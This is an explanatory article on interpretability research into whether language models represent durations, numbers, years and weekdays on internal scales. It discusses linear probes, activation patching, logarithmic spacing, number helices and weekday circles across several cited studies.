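# Do Language Models Represent Elapsed Time and Planning Horizons as Internal Scales?

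## What would it mean for a language model to have an internal scale of time?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Suppose a user tells the model that a parcel will arrive in "3 weeks" and a bridge will open in "3 years", then asks which will happen first. The model will almost certainly name the parcel. It may represent each interval as a quantity, with 3 weeks at one point on an internal scale and 3 years further along. Or it may have learned only which words tend to appear together. In ordinary text, "weeks" appears near "soon" and "delivery", while "years" appears near "long-term" and "construction". These associations could produce the right answer without the model representing either interval as a quantity.

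A language model's answer looks the same whether or not the model has an internal scale of time, so the question is still open and researchers look inside the model. An internal scale is an arrangement of the model's internal states in which position reflects the size of a quantity, whatever words express it. Independence from wording is the hardest condition to meet. A scale should put "3 weeks" and "21 days" in nearly the same place because they name the same interval. It should keep "3 weeks" and "3 years" apart despite their similar wording, because 3 years is about 52 times as long.

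### How researchers read and change internal states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or digits, and models differ in where they split. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and found that Llama-3 keeps 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral, another open model, splits all of them. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. The Llama model that Cacioli studied has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, which makes it a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A scale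 of time, if the model has one, would be a line or curve through that space.

The most common tool for finding such a line is the linear probe. A researcher runs many texts through the model, records the hidden states, and fits a simple formula that predicts a known property of each text from its hidden state. Where the property is a category, the formula is a score for each category, *Wh* + *b*, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out, with *h* the hidden state and *W* and *b* the fitted weights. Where the property is a number, such as a year, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, choose the weights that minimise

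‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Here *A* holds the hidden states, *Y* holds the true values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the probe predicts well on texts it was not trained on, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe's ability to extract information from a model does not show that the model itself extracts it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished and the model plays no part in how the probe works. A probe can also memorise its training examples. One check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. The risk of memorisation is greatest when there are few examples. Cacioli's probe for number size had 4,096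 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer, so the fit did not show which layers mattered.

Principal component analysis finds, without using labels, the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then, among the directions at right angles to it, the one with the most remaining variation, and so on. If durations line up from short to long along one of the leading directions, the researcher's labels cannot have put them in that order. But the leading directions may reflect something other than duration. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several components mostly separated types of entity. The method may also miss a quantity that the model uses but that accounts for little of the variation.

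To learn what a model uses, a researcher has to change a hidden state and watch the output. One way is ablation, which removes part of the state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe replacing part of the model's internal state with zeros or with its average over a dataset. They consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the model. A researcher can also remove a single direction or plane and keep the rest. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, compute *h*′ = (*I* − *P*)*h*, where *P* picks out the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane, and then train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe fails, the readable information lay in that plane, but only a change in the model's output would be evidence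 that the model needed it. An unchanged output is hard to interpret because some models have backup components that take over when researchers disable the main one.

Activation patching replaces part of the model's state with the same part from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of its internal state, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the inserted part carried information about the landmark. The same procedure could save the state at "3 years" and insert it while the model processes a prompt about "3 weeks".

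In activation patching, copying state from an intact prompt into an altered one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Copying from the altered prompt into the intact one tests whether the state was necessary, and neither result implies the other. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, and the finding holds only for prompts like them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the conclusion can also depend on how a researcher alters the prompt and scores the output.

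Steering adds a vector to the hidden state as the model runs, *h* ← *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. If the output shifts as expected, the direction can influence behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. A large α can also push the hidden state outside the range that ordinary text produces. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, steered a small open model, Qwen3-4B, between short-term and long-term options, and found that its text got worse once the strength reached 60.

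### Four quantities that go by the name of time

A prompt dated 3 March 2025 might ask a model for a plan to cut a company's costs over ten years. That prompt involves at least four quantities.

The date is a position in the calendar. Gurnee and Tegmark studied it using the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines. The text doesn't need to mention a date, because a model that has learned who Cleopatra was can infer the period from her name.

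"Ten years" is a duration, or length of time. In this prompt it also sets a time horizon, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues define as the future moment at which outcomes are evaluated against an objective. A sentence can state a duration without setting a horizon, as in "the war lasted ten years."

Elapsed time is the amount of clock time or text that has passed since some event. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) separates the two by giving models token counts in some conditions and timestamps in others. Zhang and Marin-Llobet used only text. Their documents switch between English and German every three sentences, and their probes recover the number of sentences since the last switch. No word in the document states that number, so these probes cannot rely on one, whereas a probe for "ten years" might simply detect the word "years".

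Look-ahead concerns the model's own writing. While the model writes the first heading of the cost plan, its hidden state may or may not already carry information about the last one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguish look-ahead from time horizons because look-ahead spans positions in a token sequence, while a horizon spans real time. A model could prepare a rhyme several words early without representing a week, and it could place "a century" correctly on a scale without looking ahead past the next token.

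METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's "time horizon" as how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is different from all four of these quantities.

### Ordinal, linear and logarithmic scales

An ordinal scale preserves only order. It places an hour before a day and a day before a year, but the distances between them have no meaning. On a linear scale, an interval *t* has position *a* + *bt*, where *a* and *b* are constants, so the distance between two intervals is proportional to their difference, |*t*₁ − *t*₂|. On a logarithmic scale, the position is *a* + *b* log *t*, and the distance is proportional to |log *t*₁ − log *t*₂|, which depends only on the ratio between the intervals. One hour and two hours are therefore as far apart as 50 years and 100 years.

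The contrast is easiest to see with intervals of very different lengths. The table shows where four of them fall on a one-metre line that runs from an hour at the left end to a century at the right.

| Interval | Seconds | Logarithm (base 10) | Position, linear scale | Position, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3,600 | 3.56 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Day | 86,400 | 4.94 | 0.003 cm | 23 cm |
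| Year (365 days) | 31,536,000 | 7.50 | 1 cm | 66 cm |
| Century | 3,153,600,000 | 9.50 | 100 cm | 100 cm |

If hidden states followed a linear scale of seconds, the states for an hour, a day and a year would lie very close together, and the state for a century would be far away. The gap from year to century would be about 99 times the gap from day to year. On a logarithmic scale, the four states would be more spread out, and the widest gap between neighbours would be from day to year, because a year is 365 times as long as a day and a century is only 100 times as long as a year. A researcher can therefore tell the two scales apart from the ranking of the distances alone. An ordinal scale makes no prediction about the gaps. Using hours instead of seconds would not change these rankings, because it would shrink every linear distance by the same factor and leave the logarithmic distances unchanged.

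A linear probe does not presuppose a linear scale, since a researcher can train one to predict the logarithm of a duration as easily as the duration itself. Cacioli also argues that a logarithmic scale is smooth enough for linear probes to recover raw values from it, so a successful probe is poor evidence about the scale's spacing. A scale may also curve through the space of hidden states, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for time horizons in Qwen3-4B. The straight-line distance between two points on a curve is shorter than the distance along it, so a scale that is linear along the curve can look compressed at long range.

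### Four tests of an internal scale

The weakest claim about an internal scale is that the quantity can be decoded, meaning that a probe predicts it on new examples and does clearly better than a suitable control. A probe could succeed at this even if the model had no scale. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, and a probe could produce a map by giving each feature the right coordinates, so that only the probe contained the geography. The same could happen with decades. To check, they left whole blocks, such as a century or a decade, out of the probe's training and tested whether it still placed the missing entries sensibly. They accept that this does not fully rule out separate features, since the features might follow other boundaries.

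A stronger claim is that the values are ordered and spaced as a particular scale requires. Cacioli tested this with 19 durations from one second to one year. He put each into five carrier sentences, averaged the hidden states, and measured the distance between every pair of durations. He then compared how well those distances fit a linear formula, a logarithmic formula, and a power law that can take any degree of compression between the two. In the upper 16 layers of Llama and Mistral, the linear formula never fit best. The logarithmic formula fit best at 7 layers in Llama and 12 in Mistral, and the power law fit best at the rest. These results probably show only that the spacing is log-like, because, as Cacioli notes, other smooth forms of compression would give similar correlations.

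The arrangement should also hold when the wording changes. It might instead reflect spelling. Edit distance measures differences in spelling by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Turning "3 weeks" into "3 years" takes three changes, while turning it into "21 days", the same interval, takes six. If hidden states followed spelling, "3 weeks" would be closer to "3 years" than to "21 days". *The Other Mind* (2025) compares edit distance with numerical distance for years in ten models. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the years from 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and in three date formats. The natural way to reword a duration is to change its unit, and this poses a problem for Cacioli's orderly spacing, because "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" occupy distinct places in the models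 he studied.

The last requirement is that the model uses the arrangement to produce its output. Researchers have to establish this by intervention, because probes can read information that plays no part in the model's answers. The intervention also has to separate the duration from the words used to express it. If patching "3 years" into a prompt about "3 weeks" changes the answer, the model may be responding only to the different unit word. A better experiment would patch in the state from "1,095 days", which is three years, and separately the state from "21 days", which is three weeks. If the model relies on a scale, the first patch should make it answer as though the prompt had named three years, and the second should leave its answer unchanged. Both patches should have much the same effect on a model that relies on the unit word, because both expressions end in "days".

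## How do language models represent the size of a number?

"21 days" consists of a number and a unit, and a model has to process the number before it can place the duration on a scale. Some researchers have found directions in the hidden states along which a quantity rises steadily. Others report that models encode each digit separately, arrange numbers on circles, or space them logarithmically. These findings may be compatible, because the experiments used different numbers, layers and measures, and a hidden state can contain more than one code.

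### Directions along which a quantity rises

If a user asks when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, the model has to supply a number, 1902, that is not in the prompt. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used such questions to look for directions in a model's hidden states that correlate with numeric properties. They chose 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then used partial least squares regression to find the few directions that best predict the number in the model's answer. In Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variation in birth years. For elevation, the regression accounted for only 43%. When the researchers shuffled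 the labels, it found no such relationship.

They next added single directions to the hidden states at increasing strength. One direction moved the model's answer for Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012, and the opposite direction moved it down to 1880. Across 100 people not used in the regression, the average rank correlation between the strength and the year in the answer was 0.84.

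Heinzerling and Inui call such a representation monotonic, meaning that it preserves the order of the values but not necessarily their spacing. When they shifted the model's representation of the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, upwards from 40,000, the model's answers jumped to 1.3 billion and then stayed at 7.5 billion. These are roughly the populations of China and of the Earth, and they suspect that the model tends to output these numbers because they are common in its training text.

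The directions also affected properties other than the ones they were named for. The birth-year direction changed the model's answers about death years, which is reasonable because people born later tend to die later, but answers about unrelated properties changed too. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. One possible explanation is that the smaller model uses a general direction from small to large and converts it into years, metres or inhabitants depending on context.

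### Digits and circles

Levy and Geva argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) that models encode each digit of a number separately, as a position on a circle of ten, rather than the number as a single magnitude. Cacioli considers this the most serious threat to claims about magnitude. In a pure digit code with circles of equal size, 200 would be closer to 300, which differs from it in one digit, than to 199, which differs in all three.

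Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a code that combines circles with a line. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. After GPT-J's first layer, the hidden states for successive integers showed patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and also a direction that rises in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99. They therefore modelled the hidden state for a number *a* as

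helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*ₖ), sin(2π*a*/*T*ₖ)]ᵀ

Each pair of cosine and sine terms gives the number an angle on a circle, and the period *T* is how far one counts before returning to the same point. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle of period 10 encodes the last digit. The term *a* stretches the circles along a line into a helix. The fitted matrix *C* converts these nine terms into a vector with as many dimensions as the hidden state.

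With this code, a model can add numbers by adding angles, the way people add hours on a clock face. The table shows this for 27 + 48, leaving out full turns of 360°.

| Period | Degrees per unit | Angle of 27 | Angle of 48 | Sum of the angles | Angle of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 36° | 252° | 288° | 180° | 180° |
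| 100 | 3.6° | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 270° |

The circle of period 10 gives an answer that ends in 5, and the circle of period 100 narrows it to 75 or 175. The linear term decides between the two. The hidden state holds the cosines and sines of the angles, not the angles themselves, so to add two angles the model would need something like the identity cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. For the last digit, this gives (−0.31 × 0.31) − (−0.95 × −0.95), or about −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use such identities but could not isolate the calculation.

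Researchers traced where GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry the codes for the two numbers to the last token of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward blocks, which transform the state at a single token, build the code for the sum in layers 14 to 18, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

The best evidence that GPT-J uses the helix comes from activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the hidden state for the right one. At the best layer, inserting the complete hidden state raised the model's score for the correct answer by 8.34. The nine-term helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix from the hidden state hurt performance about as much as removing the whole state. The principal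 components worked better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J's hidden states probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

A plain number line would have to be very precise to be useful for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an *R*² of 0.997 and used positions on it to add. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The circles help by separating consecutive integers, which are 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100 and 36° apart on the circle of period 10. GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, so the last digit was still right.

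In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately a probe can read a number from its embedding, the vector that a model looks up for a token before the first layer. They used Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which store each integer from 0 to 999 as one token. Each model has only one embedding per number, so the probe had to identify numbers that were not in its training data. A probe built from sines and cosines identified them with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model and outperformed linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy dropped to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

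The scoring counted only exact hits, so a linear probe that read 640 as 642 would fail despite getting the size almost right. The result is good evidence that embeddings identify each number exactly, but weak evidence that they lack a scale of size. One model, OLMo 2 32B, barely showed the wave-like pattern and still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so competent arithmetic doesn't require the pattern. In Llama 3 1B, Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that their probe misread, and errors in additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

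*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the pattern found in the embeddings persists in later layers. The study tested every layer of six models on numbers in ordinary sentences, and the sinusoidal probe did not do consistently worse than the others in any model.

### Weber's law and logarithmic spacing

Weber's law comes from nineteenth-century research on perception. It concerns the smallest change that a person can notice, and states that

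Δ*S*/*S* = *k*

where *S* is the size of a stimulus, Δ*S* is the smallest noticeable change and *k* is a constant. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 grams will need an extra 20 grams to notice a change at 1,000. Suppose that each just-noticeable step takes up the same length on an internal scale. The steps cover more and more grams as the weight grows, so position on the scale rises with the logarithm of the weight.

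Weber's law, applied to numbers in a language model, predicts a logarithmic scale. The hidden states for 10 and 20 should be as far apart as those for 500 and 1,000, and much further apart than those for 500 and 510.

Some of the evidence comes from models' answers. *The Other Mind* describes an experiment in which 12 models rated the similarity of pairs of numbers between 1525 and 2524. Logarithmic distance best predicted most models' ratings, although the pattern changed when the prompt called the same numbers years.

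Cacioli measured the distances between the hidden states for his 26 numbers, using the same method as for durations. The logarithmic formula fitted these distances better than the linear one in all 16 upper layers of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic formula explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear formula. The logarithmic formula also fitted better in Qwen2.5-7B, but less closely than in the other two models.

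Cacioli tested whether digit count could explain this result, since larger numbers also have more digits. The logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variation on its own, while digit count explained 8% to 15%. He also tested word frequency, because small numbers are more common in text. Nouns he matched to the numbers for frequency showed no comparable arrangement.

Frequency may still explain how the spacing arises in training. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of an integer *n* fell roughly in proportion to *n*^−0.77. A system with limited precision does best to make its finest distinctions among the most common values. For a distribution close to this one, this produces an approximately logarithmic scale. The argument is plausible but rests on a correlation. A proper test would be to train models on text with a different distribution of numbers and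 see whether the spacing changed.

The link between this spacing and behaviour is weaker. Cacioli asked models which of two quantities was larger, with the quantities written as expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89.2% when one was three times the other, as Weber's law would suggest. Mistral has the same logarithmic spacing, but the absolute difference between the numbers predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did. Cacioli also shifted Llama's hidden states along a direction that tracks magnitude. At layer 5, this affected the answer about four times as much as a shift along a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it affected the answer only 1.2 times as much. He tried only one direction at each layer, so the late layers may use magnitude in another form.

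### The jump at 10 and at 100

A smooth scale has no jumps at particular numbers. The steps from 98 to 99 and from 99 to 100 are both about 1%, so the two gaps between hidden states should be almost equal.

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) compared the logarithmic formula with a version that adds a fixed amount whenever two numbers have different digit counts. He tested both on six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and two versions of Llama. For the numbers from 4 to 20, the second version matched the distances better at every layer in his main analysis, which covered roughly the upper half of each model. The gap between 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average gap between other neighbouring numbers. He found no such jump at 15, where the digit count stays the same.

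The effect looked much larger at 100 than at 10. Adding the jump improved the rank correlation with the measured distances by 0.02 to 0.09 for the numbers from 4 to 20, and by 0.16 to 0.48 for the numbers from 70 to 130. These gains are not quite comparable, because the added jump was 1 in both tests, which is larger relative to the distance from 70 to 130 (0.62 in natural logarithms) than to the distance from 4 to 20 (1.61). The jump itself seems real, since adding one at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, improved the correlation by 0.04 at most.

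Tokenisation cannot be the only cause of the jump in hidden states when a number gains a digit, though an extra token may strengthen the jump in some models. Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi all use an extra token for each added digit. Llama 3 stores every integer up to 999 as a single token, but its hidden states jump as well. At 100 the improvement for Llama was 0.32, more than for Mistral, Gemma or Qwen. GPT-J stores the integers up to 361 as single tokens, and Kantamneni and Tegmark still found a sharp break at 100 in its first principal component.

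Cacioli also checked whether any familiar category would produce a jump. Temperatures from −20 to 100 °C showed no jump between "cold" and "hot", although that boundary is vague, which makes this a weak test. He then gave the models made-up words such as "glorp" and "blicket" with a stated order. The hidden states followed the order closely, but the jump at the corresponding place was slight, with improvements of 0.004 to 0.017. Models can evidently arrange items in order from context alone, and most of the jump seems to depend on how people write numbers.

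If "99 days" and "100 days" lie far apart in a model, some of that distance reflects the extra digit rather than the extra day. The logarithmic spacing remains despite this jump where numbers gain a digit. At the boundary of 10, the jump explained a further 5% to 27% of the variation in distance, depending on the model. A probe for duration could therefore pick up digit count along with size, and its errors would be hard to notice if the longer durations in the test also had more digits.

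### How the accounts fit together

A hidden state with thousands of dimensions can hold several of these codes at once. The value along one direction may increase with the size of a number, while positions on a set of circles identify the number exactly and another direction encodes how many digits it has. The methods are sensitive to different codes. A sinusoidal probe can recover a circle even if the circle contributes little to the distances between whole hidden states, which mostly reflect whatever varies most.

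The accounts conflict if any of them is meant to describe the whole hidden state. Two numbers that differ by *d* lie 2*r* |sin(π*d*/*T*)| apart on a circle of radius *r* and period *T*. Their distance on the helix therefore depends only on their difference, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 80 and 90. Under Weber's law, 10 and 20 should be almost six times as far apart as 80 and 90.

Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of numbers. Of the 26 numbers in Cacioli's study of Weber's law, 16 are multiples of ten, which all fall on the same point of each circle of period 2, 5 or 10, so the distances he measured could hardly have revealed those circles. He had planned to search for periodic patterns if the other formulas fitted badly, but they fitted well and he never ran the search. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly with the integers from 0 to 99, where the last digit varies constantly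 and the range of sizes is narrower. Cacioli's result is best read as a finding about approximate size, and theirs as a finding about the exact values that addition needs. Measuring the code for size and the periodic code on the same numbers at the same layers would show how much each contributes.

### From numbers to durations

Cacioli found log-like spacing for durations, but the models did no better than guessing when he asked which of two durations was longer. Llama was right 47.9% of the time and Mistral 47.1%. They may have scored poorly because they failed to convert between units. The hidden states for one duration in two different units were less alike than those for two different durations in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but he did not run that version, and the models might compare durations well if all of them were in seconds.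 The unit words may also account for some of the spacing, since they too run in order from "second" to "year".

Heinzerling and Inui define a quantity as a value paired with a unit, and a code for numbers supplies only the value. It places 90 far above 2, but 90 minutes is shorter than 2 hours. To place a duration correctly, a model has to multiply the number by the length of the unit. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

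log *t* = log *n* + log *u*

where *n* is the number and *u* is the length of the unit in seconds. In base 10, "3 weeks" gives 0.48 + 5.78 and "21 days" gives 1.32 + 4.94, and both come to 6.26. The residual stream is itself a running sum, so a transformer could in principle combine the two parts in this way. The unit would have to shift the hidden state along the same direction as the number, and by the right amount: replacing "days" with "weeks" should move it as far as multiplying the number by seven. The separate positions of "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" suggest that the models Cacioli tested do not do this, at least at the token where he measured them.

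## How do language models represent years, months and dates?

Years are easier to place on a scale than durations because a year such as "1902" needs no unit conversion. Years also allow a test that stated durations do not, which is whether a probe can recover a year from a name alone, without using digits. Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test in 2023, and later work on dates builds on it.

### Dates that the text leaves out

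Gurnee and Tegmark gave each model a bare name, title or headline, such as "Cleopatra" or "Stephen King's It", and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They tested Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller Pythia models. They trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the date, and scored it on unseen items by *R*², the share of the variation in dates that it explains. For comparison, they trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

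The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B. Its last two columns show the linear probe's error when the training data included the period in question and when it left out the whole century, decade or year. The error for an item is the share of items whose predicted dates are closer to that item's true date than its own prediction is, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Date to predict | Items | Span | *R*², linear | *R*², nonlinear | Error, period included | Error, period left out |
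|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a historical figure | 37,539 | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release of a song, film or book | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Publication of a headline | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one, so a weighted sum seems to capture nearly all the date information these probes can find. The years could still lie along a gentle arc rather than a straight line, since a linear probe can recover the order of points on either.

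The models probably draw on what they learned in training about the person or event, though a probe might also pick up the style of a name. "Blanche of Castile", for example, sounds medieval even to someone who has never heard of her. A clue in the name itself would be available from the start, but the scores rose through the first half of the layers before levelling off. Larger models also did better, with *R*² on headlines rising from 0.564 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.746 in the largest.

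Asking for the date in the prompt made little difference to the probe's scores, so the models seem to retrieve the date even without being asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. For headlines, the probe worked better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there.

Leaving a whole period out of the probe's training data tests whether the probe has only attached a number to each century or decade it saw. The error barely rose for dates, but for places around the world it more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, when the researchers left out whole countries. The evidence for a continuous arrangement is therefore better for time than for geography.

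The researchers also left out whole types of item to test whether types such as books and films share one scale. The error for historical figures stayed at 0.149, but the error for entertainment rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The entertainment predictions remained in roughly the right order, so the probe may have placed a whole type too early or too late.

To test whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons in the feed-forward blocks whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this activation at various values while the model completed sentences of the form "… was written in 19" changed the predicted decade for a famous song, a film and a book.

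The neuron doesn't appear to be specific to dates. When the researchers set it to zero and ran the model on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year. Most of the others were words in song and album titles. For another neuron that they identified with time, none of the ten were digits of a year. Much of the text was about entertainment, which may explain some of this, but these neurons probably carry information about popular music as well as time. Heinzerling and Inui's experiments on birth years are stronger evidence that models use their representations of time, because changing the model's activations along one direction shifted its answers steadily across more than a century.

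### Weekdays and months on a circle

Weekdays and months repeat, unlike years. On a line from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, Sunday and the following Monday are as far apart as two days can be, even though they are consecutive. Data analysts face the same problem with clock times. *Machine Learning to Predict Digital Frustration from Clickstream Data* (2025) converts each hour *h* into the pair sin(2π*h*/24), cos(2π*h*/24), which puts the hours on a circle and keeps 23:00 close to midnight.

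A model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, 51.4° apart, and add days by adding angles, as with the number helix. If Monday is at 0°, Saturday is at 257.1°, and adding two days (102.9°) gives 360°, which is Monday again. Months work the same way in steps of 30°. If January is at 0°, four months after October is 270° + 120° = 390°, or 30°, which is February. The circle records only the position within a cycle, so this Monday and a Monday ten years from now share a point. To represent a full date, a model would need to represent the year separately.

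In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and examined the shape each group produced. In both models, the vectors in one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and those in another did the same for the months.

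Engels and colleagues treat a circle as a single two-dimensional feature because its two coordinates cannot vary independently. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how hard each was to break into simpler parts. The three circular groups they had picked out by eye ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. One contained the years of the twentieth century. Those years never repeat, so a circular arrangement does not by itself show that a model treats a quantity as cyclical.

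To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues then asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and GPT-2 only 8 and 10. GPT-2 also has the circles, so having them is not enough for calendar arithmetic.

The intervention worked in three steps. Engels and colleagues reduced the hidden states at the weekday to their five leading principal components, and trained a probe to map each day α, numbered from 0 to 6, to

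circle(α) = [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]

The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day. They set everything else in the hidden state to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could influence the answer. If the prompt is "Two days from Monday" and the researchers replace Monday's position with Thursday's, a model that uses the circle should answer "Saturday".

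In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the models' preference between the old and new answers almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state did. It usually worked better than replacing all five components with those from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

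This is good evidence that the circle is sufficient to identify the day, but it doesn't show how the model does the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama handles weekdays, months and hours with some of the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition. Their activity tracks the total before it wraps around. The model may therefore read "Saturday" from the circle, treat it as the sixth day, add 2 to get 8, and then convert 8 into Monday, rather than calculate the answer by rotating around the circle.

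There are so few days and months that the exact shape of their representations is also hard to confirm. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extended its sinusoidal probe to weekdays, but holding one day back for testing left only six for fitting the probe.

### What lies between two weekdays

Researchers call a curve or surface along which hidden states lie a manifold. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) credit Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) with a formal account that relates the geometry of hidden states to the structure of the quantity they represent. They also cite Tiblias and colleagues (2026), who use supervised multidimensional scaling, among those who have recovered real relationships between times and places from hidden states.

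A curve can preserve the order of values even where a straight line fits badly. But researchers observe only a limited number of points and draw the curve through them, which doesn't show whether the stretches between the points represent anything in the model. This matters for time because a true scale should have room for intermediate values.

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral's circle of weekdays represents time continuously. In a late layer, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday.

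Gupta and colleagues tested this interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and report their main results for Llama. They combined 22 clock times with all seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The hidden states shifted in the direction that Engels and colleagues described, but by at most 6.3°. If the circle were a continuous clock with each day centred on noon, midnight would be about 26° from noon, halfway to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

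The weekdays formed a circle in the second and third principal components, while the first mostly tracked clock time. Almost all the information about the hour lay outside the circle. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the state for Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size from late towards early, in a direction outside the circle, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier, and the opposite shift moved it 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore seems to represent the time of day outside the weekday circle, in a form that affects its output.

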